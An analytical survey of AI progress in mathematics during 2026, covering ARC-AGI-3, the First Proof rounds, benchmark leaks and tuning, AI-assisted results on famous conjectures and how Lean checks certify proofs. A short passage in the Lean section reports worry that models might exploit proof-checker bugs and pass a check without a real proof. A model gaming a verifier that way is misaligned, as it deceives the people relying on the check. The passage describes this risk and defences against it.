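A new mathematics problem resembles the mathematics a model was trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 (2026) to test how well a system learns in an unfamiliar situation. Each task is a small interactive game without instructions, and the player must experiment to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games.

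In March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 percent with its Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its decisions. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different harness.

The second harness used OpenAI's features for managing context, the record of earlier steps that a model can consult. A model that loses track of earlier findings in a long game has to work them out again, so better record-keeping could raise the score a great deal without changing the model.

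The lower score is better for comparing models, because they all use the same Standard harness. The higher score may be a better guide to what a machine can do with suitable equipment, and we would let a mathematician take notes. But these games are easy for people, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a machine can solve hard problems. It mainly weakens the argument that machines will fail at hard problems because they can't cope with anything unfamiliar.

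### Fresh problems that need a proof

First Proof comes closer to testing what optimists and agnostics disagree about. Eleven mathematicians compiled ten questions from their own research whose answers they had found but not published. They released the questions on February 5, 2026, and kept their solutions encrypted until February 13. Each solution was about five pages or less. Most of the questions were lemmas, intermediate results that mathematicians prove on the way to something larger.

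In preliminary tests with one attempt per question, the best public models solved two of the ten questions, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, told the Harvard Gazette for its article *When you do the math, humans still rule*. Another organizer, the Fields medalist Martin Hairer, said in the same article that he found it hard to believe that models of this type would suddenly start producing genuinely new insights.

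Anyone could take part in the first round and nobody formally graded the answers, so it was not a controlled test. OpenAI spent a week on the problems with an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought at least six of the solutions were probably correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of them. Pachocki also admitted that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organizers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much of the work the machine had done.

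Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) were much stricter in the second round, which they describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran four AI systems themselves, gave each one 24 hours, and allowed no human help. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the solutions, which were labeled with random animal names so that the referees didn't know which system had written which. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was so confident a mathematician in the field could fix it that she wouldn't need to see the correction.

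Between them, the systems passed on seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, a harness that makes many calls to several companies' models, did best. It was built by a mostly academic team. *ProofCouncil* (2026), its developers' paper, reports six solved problems, while First Proof later counted seven.

The problems that were hardest for people were not always the hardest for machines. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to solve a problem about an equation with random noise, and one system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees. Larry Guth of MIT had spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on a problem about four-dimensional rectangles, but none of the four systems made substantial progress on it.

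In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we should expect uneven results like these. They deny that all intelligent beings can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and they think AI will combine abilities beyond any person's with mistakes that few people would make. On this view, a system that fails in an odd way may still have great ability, and a brilliant success doesn't show that it has abilities of other kinds. So it would be a mistake to infer from the noise problem that machines can solve whatever takes people a month, or from the rectangles that they can't solve what takes people a few days.

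The second round also showed how hard it is to keep a problem new. Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had recently proved after about four years of intermittent work. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved the variant, all by adapting his published proof. Some solutions copied his terminology, and even his letter labels, without citing his paper. Recognizing that an existing proof can be adapted is a real mathematical skill, but the result is weak evidence about whether the systems could have proved the original conjecture.

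For the third round, in October 2026, the organizers chose problems with solutions of up to twelve pages. They also introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores of all five systems, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page lists the models they used.

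| System | Underlying models | Problems solved out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra by itself | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with no answer to five |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. As on ARC-AGI-3, the software around the model made a large difference, sometimes for the worse. ProofCouncil did better than Astra by itself, but MerLean, which also used Astra, did worse. ProofCouncil's run also cost more than Astra's, and First Proof (2026) put the figures at $1,888 and $36.

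Each round had only ten problems, so luck could affect the scores. ProofCouncil went from seven to nine between June and October, but a system that solves 70 percent of such problems on average would get at least nine right in about 15 percent of rounds. The rise from two in February to Astra's seven in October is much harder to explain by luck, since a system that solves 20 percent on average would get at least seven right less than once in a thousand rounds. The problems were different each time, but the organizers were allowing longer proofs, so there is no obvious reason to think the problems had become easier.

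None of the rounds had a proper human baseline. Nature reported that the systems in the second round fell short of top mathematicians at solving problems. But the organizers accepted only problems that their contributors had already solved, so people had a perfect score by design. Nobody asked a mathematician to solve ten problems from ten fields in a day, and one pair of contributors had worked on theirs for four to five months. It is fair to conclude that the machines did worse than the specialists did collectively, but probably better than any one mathematician would have done in the same time.

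The machines' write-ups were also weaker than their proofs. In October the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for writing. These faults would matter a great deal to a journal editor, but less to someone who only wants to know whether a machine can find a proof.

### Research without an answer key

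First Proof gives a system a precise question, and a referee who rejects the answer can usually point to the step that fails. Most research has neither advantage. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary research. They gave AI agents (models that can carry out long computer tasks by themselves) the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one case with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

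Writing and running the code was therefore not enough. A researcher also has to decide which experiments would answer the question and what their results mean, and a program can't easily grade those decisions. This fits Narayanan's claim that AI is much better at tasks whose results people can verify.

But two cases can't establish a general pattern, and the models were older than the ones in First Proof's third round. The judges had also written papers on the same questions, so they may have been unusually good at noticing weaknesses or unusually attached to their own approach. Whether an experiment is convincing is also harder to settle than whether a lemma is false.

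Nobody has a good test for the most creative parts of mathematics either, so we have the least evidence about abilities that many mathematicians value most. After the second round, Abouzaid and his colleagues wrote that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures, definitions or frameworks, which they consider at least as important as proofs. Twenty-five Fields medalists took a similar view in an open letter in September 2026. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that they called problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

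### Leaked answers, faulty items and tuning

A score can also be misleading about the very tasks on the test. Landgrebe and Smith describe several ways in which this happens.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems on which the best models were scoring near 80 percent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting its results on the benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

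A test that rejects correct programs makes models look worse than they are, while a memorized solution makes them look better. The figure of 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole set, because the auditors chose problems that were difficult for the model, which is where one would expect broken tests. The audit shows that the score was unreliable, but it doesn't show how good the models were.

A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes code that isn't publicly available. The leading models scored about 23 percent when it came out, compared with more than 70 percent for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so only part of the gap can come from leaked answers.

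Leaks of test questions into training data are difficult to rule out. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess it. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects leaks reliably in every setting.

Companies can also tune their models to a test without seeing its answers. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking the public which of two anonymous replies they prefer. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tries ten equally good versions, luck alone will typically put the best score about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Landgrebe and Smith see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their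 target.

They also apply their argument about non-ergodicity to tests. Even a flawless test samples a fixed range of situations, so a high score can't show that a system will do well when conditions change. The score is still evidence, though not a guarantee. Someone who has passed a driving test in one town may have trouble in another, yet we would rather be driven by her than by someone who failed. If a system keeps doing well when testers change the problems, we have better reason to expect it to cope with the next change.

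The best way to guard against leaks is to use unpublished problems and replace them after each round, as First Proof does. A system may still find something close to the answer in the literature, as happened with Schwartz's problem. But on three of the second-round problems, including the one about random noise, the referees found that the systems' arguments differed from the human solutions, so they could not have come from a leaked copy of those solutions.

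In a paper dated October 9, 2026, Landgrebe and Smith call for tests with hidden material that testers keep renewing, and they predict that machines will fail them. Five days later, First Proof published its third round, which fits most of their description, and a machine solved nine out of ten problems. Most proofs by people only recombine familiar material, so if Landgrebe and Smith objected that the machine's proofs did the same, they would need to explain which new problems they expect machines to fail on.

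They concede that an unreliable test score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, and that models continue to improve, though more modestly, on tests that resist leaks. They say the audits of existing tests weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence that it is impossible.

### How much a high score settles

Machines can now find short proofs for fresh, well-defined research problems, usually within a day and without an expert's help, so it is too cautious to still suspend judgment about whether they can. Finding such proofs is only one part of what mathematicians do, but many people doubted machines could do it at the beginning of 2026, when the best public models solved two problems out of ten. An optimist can also point out that low scores have recently been a poor guide to what machines would be unable to do six months later.

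It is less clear how well success on short proofs predicts success on long ones. Suppose a major theorem requires ten intermediate results, each about as hard as a First Proof problem. If its successes were independent, a system that solved 90 percent of such problems would get all ten right about 35 percent of the time, and one that solved 70 percent would do so about 3 percent of the time. An optimist can reply that the system doesn't have to succeed on its first attempt. It can try again if a formal checker can identify the mistakes, and ProofCouncil's attempts in October cost less than $200 per problem.

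Trying again helps only if a failure was bad luck. It wouldn't have helped much with Guth's rectangles, where none of the systems had a promising idea. The calculation also assumes that someone has already divided the theorem into the right ten steps. The First Proof organizers say that identifying such lemmas takes significant effort, and in their test people had already identified them.

The case for agnosticism is stronger outside mathematics and programming. Controlled tests, like the short-range forecasts, mostly cover tasks whose results can be checked, so machines will tend to do worse on other tasks than their scores suggest. The results from Kirgis and colleagues are consistent with this, but we would need many more studies like theirs to know how large the gap is.

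Even in mathematics, tests with known answers are becoming less useful. FrontierMath Tier 4 can hardly show whether a later model is better than Astra, because almost no problems are left for it to get right. First Proof plans another round for January 2027, but each round requires mathematicians to hold back new results and about thirty experts to grade the answers. Unsolved problems, such as those in FrontierMath Erdős, have no answers to leak, but someone has to check any solution without a known one to compare it with.

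## Open problems in mathematics that machines have worked on

In 2026 machines helped people settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, but they failed on many others. Epoch AI ran GPT-6 Astra with a fixed budget on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the model solved two. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 10 percent. In the well-known successes, companies and mathematicians chose the problem, spent as much as they liked, and announced the result if they succeeded.

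### Two famous conjectures that turned out to be false

On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. The conjecture is about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a 10-by-10 square grid with neighbors one unit apart, there are 180 such pairs. Erdős found better arrangements, but in 1946 he conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. More exactly, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

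To disprove this, someone has to find a δ for which it fails, however many points there are. Experiments with small arrangements don't help much. If δ were 0.01, a million points would need only about 1.15 million pairs to beat the bound, and a square grid already has nearly two million. The grid has too few pairs to beat the bound only when there are more than 2^100 points. So a disproof needs an argument about arrangements far too large to draw or store in a computer.

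*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July with the help of AI. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). You can undo it by subtracting the square of the second output from the first, so its inverse is also a polynomial map.

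The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around a point. For a map with outputs f and g, it is (∂f/∂x)(∂g/∂y) − (∂f/∂y)(∂g/∂x). In the example it equals 1 × 1 − 2y × 0, which is 1 everywhere. When the determinant is never zero, the map never sends two very close points to the same output. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the determinant of a polynomial map is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. A map with an inverse never sends two different points to the same output, however far apart they are.

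Functions that aren't polynomials can break this rule. The map from (x, y) to (e^x, ye^(−x)) also has a determinant of 1 everywhere. But the conjecture allows complex numbers, and e^x repeats every 2πi, so (0, y) and (2πi, y) both go to (1, y). Mathematicians widely believed that polynomials were too rigid to do this.

Ordinary algebra software can check a counterexample by confirming that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that two different points have the same output. Finding a counterexample is much harder. For maps with two variables, mathematicians had known since 1983 that one would need a degree above 100. Two polynomials of degree 101 have 10,506 coefficients in total, and their determinant can have 20,301, all but one of which must be zero. That means solving 20,300 equations at once, and the solutions that are easy to find are maps that do have an inverse. The conjecture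 covers any number of variables, so a counterexample with more variables and a lower degree would also refute it, but someone would still have to guess what structure makes the unwanted terms cancel.

Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by repeating the two calculations, so nobody has to trust Alpöge or an AI company. Solutions to most open problems are harder to check. If the conjecture had been true, mathematicians would have needed a proof, because no single example could have shown it.

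### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians want to know whether the equations allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of them.

On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had constructed such a flow. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes the result as blowup "with forcing", meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. The institute's official description of the problem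 allows such a force, but an example without one would be stronger.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem too. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If the allegation were true, the result would be much weaker evidence that a machine can find such a solution on its own. On November 20 the two posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. They had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* appeared the following week.

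On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three a day later, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. One contained a sign error that invalidated its main argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI revised another fourteen, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These seventeen manuscripts are only about 2 percent of the total, but few experts had yet had time to look for errors.

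Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some serious errors among those that haven't been checked in Lean. Opinions of the writing varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

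Correct results can also be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one had been formally checked.

Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model was posing its own problems, and OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If they are right, machines have started to do a part of mathematics that its defenders often reserve for people, though Buzzard's count suggests that experts didn't need answers to many of the questions.

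### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. It equals zero at the negative even integers. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their expected frequency. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million.

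Computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for the first 12 trillion zeros, as Pagel notes, but a single zero off the line would make it false. An earlier paper whose listed author is Claude proved that at least two-thirds of the zeros are on the line and don't coincide with one another. This was a large improvement on the previous record of five-twelfths, but infinitely many zeros could still be off the line.

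Alpöge's account of the full proof starts from an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement about a different kind of number system. Stepanov's argument counts points using repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, even if a tenfold root counts as ten. So if a polynomial of that degree has a tenfold root at every point being counted, there are at most 100 points. The test for a tenfold root is whether the polynomial and its first nine derivatives are all zero there. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so this method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes.

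Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude toward a harder setting that resembled it. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says Claude then proposed imitating repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For sums over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain √X links long, which is a million links when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

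Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Understanding AI judged in late November that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to say whether it had provided either.

The proof, originally 17 million lines long, has since become much shorter. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two new versions within five days, one of about 300,000 lines for readability and one of about 76,000. Alpöge said he had been joking when he put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, a figure that Pagel and CNA repeated as fact.

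There may also be a human proof. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a manuscript of more than 900 pages, written without AI, with other mathematicians. Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, people were perhaps closer to a proof than they realized, but that would not diminish Claude's contribution.

### What a Lean check guarantees

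Expert referees ordinarily read a proof until they are convinced. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proof instead. Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), which appeared a week before the Riemann announcement, sets out four questions to ask about any proof that someone says Lean has checked.

1. Does the statement in the code match what mathematicians mean?
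2. Does the code compile, so that Lean can process all of it?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?

His example for the first question is a two-line version of Fermat's last theorem. It says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false in Lean because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The error is easy to miss, and Lean would accept the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any supposed proof.

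A company called Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Anyone who knows Lean can spot an error in two lines, but the statement of this theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

The Riemann hypothesis was much easier in this respect. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of it in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote that statement, and experts had examined it before any proof existed. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers yes to all four questions. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers accepted the proof.

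People use several checkers because Lean's own kernel has had bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that people worried a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He has not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel has versions in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

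Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, but mathematicians assume the same when they rely on almost any other proof.

The result is better evidence of correctness than refereeing usually provides. Twelve referees spent four years on a 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about stacking spheres, and said they were 99 percent sure of it, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Sutherland, who ran some of the checks on the Riemann proof, put the chance of something odd in it at approximately zero.

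A Lean check certifies only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. About 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them (13 percent) the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so readers who assume that any Lean file certifies the whole paper are at fault.

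The table shows where the results from September onward stood in early December 2026.

| Result | Who announced it | Machine check | Standing among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI, September 8 | Lean proof released with the announcement | The Clay Mathematics Institute still refers to "claims" |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, October 6 | Lean code for about 290 results, sometimes not for the main theorem | Three withdrawn; Sutherland expects most to be correct or fixable |
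| Navier–Stokes without a force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November 20 | Depended on a certificate still unreleased in late November | Claimed |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude, November 20 | Complete, by several independent checkers | Lean experts certify it as correct; nobody fully understands it |

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but said the path to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

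### Unreported failures, cost and human help

Epoch AI's run is unusual because we know how many problems were attempted. OpenAI says that its model failed on thousands of other problems but has not published a list of them, and Sutherland thinks it should. If there were 3,000 failures, the 372 groups of results would be a success rate of about 11 percent. With 10,000 failures, it would be under 4 percent. Both figures count some partial progress as success, so the rate of full solutions would be lower. A list of the failures would also show which kinds of problem the model can't solve, which matters more to an agnostic than the overall rate.

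The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that over three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis, more than any other result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Because they named it in advance, Alpöge can't be accused of searching through obscure conjectures until Claude solved one. This partly answers the suspicion that companies announce whatever happened to be easy for a machine. But we can't judge the other problems from this one, and four of the seven Millennium problems still have neither an accepted nor a widely reported solution.

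Pagel made a rough count of the famous problems solved each year, using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and help from Claude. From 2015 to 2025 there were about three a year, none with a stated use of AI. In 2026 there were ten, plus three claims that the list had not yet included, and all of them involved AI. At the old rate of three a year, ten or more would be solved by chance in about one year out of 900. Some of the claims may fail, and mathematicians now use AI so widely that its presence doesn't show how much it contributed. Even so, the jump is hard to explain unless AI contributed a lot to it.

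OpenAI said that each October result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. If that figure excludes failures, and ten equally long attempts failed for every success, the total would be 33 hours per result. That is still far less than the months a mathematician can spend on a research problem. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the model or the time experts now have to spend reading hundreds of manuscripts.

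Human help is harder to measure. Epoch AI's run had no mathematician choosing a promising approach for each problem. Alpöge had been preparing for the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and he chose the approach himself. An ordinary user with the same model might have made no progress. But Alpöge hadn't proved the hypothesis before 2026 despite his preparation, so the proof apparently needed both him and Claude. Researchers could test this by letting Claude try without him, but they would now have to use a model trained before the proof became public.

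### What people had expected

Zeilberger's 2009 forecast was two hundred years, which he has since cut to fifty and then to "very soon". What he predicted hasn't happened yet, since Claude needed Alpöge's direction and GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of Epoch AI's 68 problems. But after seventeen years, machines are far ahead of the pace his original forecast implied.

In 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, expected a short golden age in which mathematicians would work with computers, followed by a time when computers could do mathematics without them. His forecast looks better today, and Alpöge's work with Claude resembles the golden age quite closely. Nobody can check yet whether that age will be short.

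People who made predictions much closer to the event did worse. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. According to Yudkowsky, a week before Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected one in 2035. The mathematics surprised the superforecasters and almost everyone else, though the superforecasters' question depends on what "solve" means, because the Clay Institute's two-year wait meant no one could collect the prize for a 2026 solution by the end of that year.

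These errors should make people less confident when they name a famous problem that machines won't solve for decades, but they are a poor reason to predict that machines will solve the remaining ones next year. For the Riemann hypothesis, an expert knew which simplified problem to start from, and there was already a formal statement to check a proof against. Some other famous problems have neither. By November, mathematicians writing a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, had needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

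### Whether solving is all of mathematics

Mathematicians now disagree much less about whether machines can prove theorems than about how much of mathematics consists of proving them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems. Jeremy Avigad, who directs a mathematics institute at Carnegie Mellon, was the first user of the proof assistant Lean and is hardly hostile to computers. But he and his co-authors are deeply concerned by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They think doing so would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

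Buzzard's examples suggest that a subtly wrong definition in a library could do damage because Lean will still accept theorems that use it. Those theorems will all be about something other than what was intended, and noticing this takes someone who knows what the definition was for.

Avigad and his colleagues want people to look after a body of knowledge that machines help to build. Zeilberger, who expects full rigor to matter less in future, has less patience with this sort of supervision and thinks that people overrate their own importance to that knowledge. Both positions are compatible with machines that can prove any theorem a person can. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects superhuman AI, so the most honored mathematicians don't all claim that people will always stay ahead.

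The most common complaint about the new proofs is that they don't explain anything. The mathematician Bryna Kra has criticized proofs that bury their ideas. David Manderscheid of the University of Tennessee, who wrote the CNA commentary, argues that if nobody knows why a result is true, nobody can apply it, and it loses its value. He cites Tao's view that mathematicians should place more value on "digestion", which means absorbing a proof, simplifying it and putting it in context.

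Manderscheid overstates his case a little. Mathematicians had spent a century proving results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and they can now use all of those results without understanding Alpöge's code. But he is right about the larger benefit. Pasten told Scientific American that a proof would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics, provided that it was correct and understood. International Business Times quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as "super excited" but slightly unsatisfied, because no human yet fully understands the proof.

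There is a little evidence that machines can help explain proofs as well as find them. Besides the shortened versions, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written an account of the proof's ideas with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. One version is 265 pages long but incomplete, because several intermediate results still lack a proof that researchers can readily follow.

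A fair test would be to give mathematicians a machine's explanation of a new proof and see whether they could use its ideas to prove something else. That would take months and many volunteers, and the results would depend on the readers as well as the machine. If machines did badly, the critics would have found a difference in ability. Until someone runs such a test, the complaint applies only to what machines have written so far, in a year when nearly all the effort went into producing proofs a checker would accept.

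### Problems without a quick check

A checker reassures people that a finished proof is correct, and it also lets a machine succeed by making many attempts. Suppose a system finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts. With a perfect checker, it has a 99 percent chance of finding and identifying at least one correct proof in 5,000 attempts. If the checker is replaced by an expert who accepts every correct proof and 1 percent of the wrong ones, she will accept an average of one correct proof and about ten wrong ones per thousand attempts, so a proof she accepts has only a 9 percent chance of being correct.

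A system that is nearly always wrong could therefore have an impressive record on checkable problems, but the October manuscripts suggest that OpenAI's model is more reliable than that. More than half of them had no Lean check, and Sutherland still expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. If he is right, the model has learned to reason soundly even when no program filters its answers, and some of that skill should carry over to other subjects that depend on long chains of reasoning. Lean checking clearly helps too, since all three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean code.

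Uncheckable problems can also become checkable. Thomas Hales and his collaborators needed about twenty working years to turn his proof of the Kepler conjecture into a formal one. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem took eleven days. Until recently, a few specialists had to check most research mathematics by reading it, but AI has now made much more of it checkable by a program. Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that software works as intended, so more of programming could become checkable in the same way.

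Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. This may be right for making a program run faster, which a computer can time. It is more doubtful for choosing which experiment to run. The machine-learning researchers who judged Kirgis and colleagues' agents rejected the results even though the engineering worked. When it takes years to find out whether an attempt succeeded, as it can in medicine or management, faster computers won't let a machine test thousands of attempts a day.

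On November 25 the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity, which he had developed over months of close work with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists have looked for such a theory for about a century. They can check the mathematics of Chandrasekaran's theory, and perhaps formalize it, but a consistent theory can still be false about the world. Most of the effects that would distinguish one theory of quantum gravity from another are far too small for current instruments to detect, so it could be decades before anyone knows whether a machine has helped to solve one of the hardest problems in science.

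## Whether belief in human specialness slows progress

In 2026 machines helped solve problems that most people had expected to stay open for decades. They might have done so sooner if Zeilberger is right that feeling superior to computers is counter-productive. His claim implies that machines would now be better at hard problems if researchers had not thought people special and everything else had been the same.

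To slow research, the belief has to change what somebody does. It could do this in at least four ways:

- **Researchers work alone.** Zeilberger wants mathematicians to stop trying to prove famous conjectures by themselves and to train computers instead, starting with modest tasks as a good teacher would.
- **Funders withdraw.** A research council that thinks machines will never reason well spends its money elsewhere.
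- **Designers copy people.** Engineers who admire human reasoning build it into their programs when another method would work better.
- **Judges are stricter with machines.** Reviewers and testers dismiss work that they would accept from a person, so they overlook promising approaches.

In 1950, Turing suspected that much of the doubt that machines could think came from wishful thinking. One objection, which he called "heads in the sand", was that it would be dreadful if machines could think, so we should hope they can't. He admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but he thought that nearly everyone likes to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectuals feel this most strongly because they value thinking highly. He offered them consolation rather than a refutation. Turing may have been right about the motive, but he gave no evidence that it affected anyone's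 research.

Zeilberger suspects a more practical motive. In *As Math Grows More Complex, Will Computers Reign?* (2014), a Quanta Magazine article, he blames "human-centric bigotry" for mathematicians' preference for pencil-and-paper proofs, and says people feel they will be "out of business". These explanations don't fit together very well, because a mathematician who was sure that computers could never do her job would have no reason to fear losing it to one.

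### The Lighthill report

The best-known case of funders withdrawing from AI began in Britain in 1972. The Science Research Council, which paid for most of the country's university science, asked the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI. Lighthill, an outsider to the field, spent two months on the survey. The Council published it with several replies in what became known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

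Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, such as machines that recognize printed characters, and of computer models of the brain and nervous system. He called the third part building robots. It was a "bridge" between the other two and included programs for conversation and common-sense problem solving. He thought this part was failing, and that without it AI was not really a single field.

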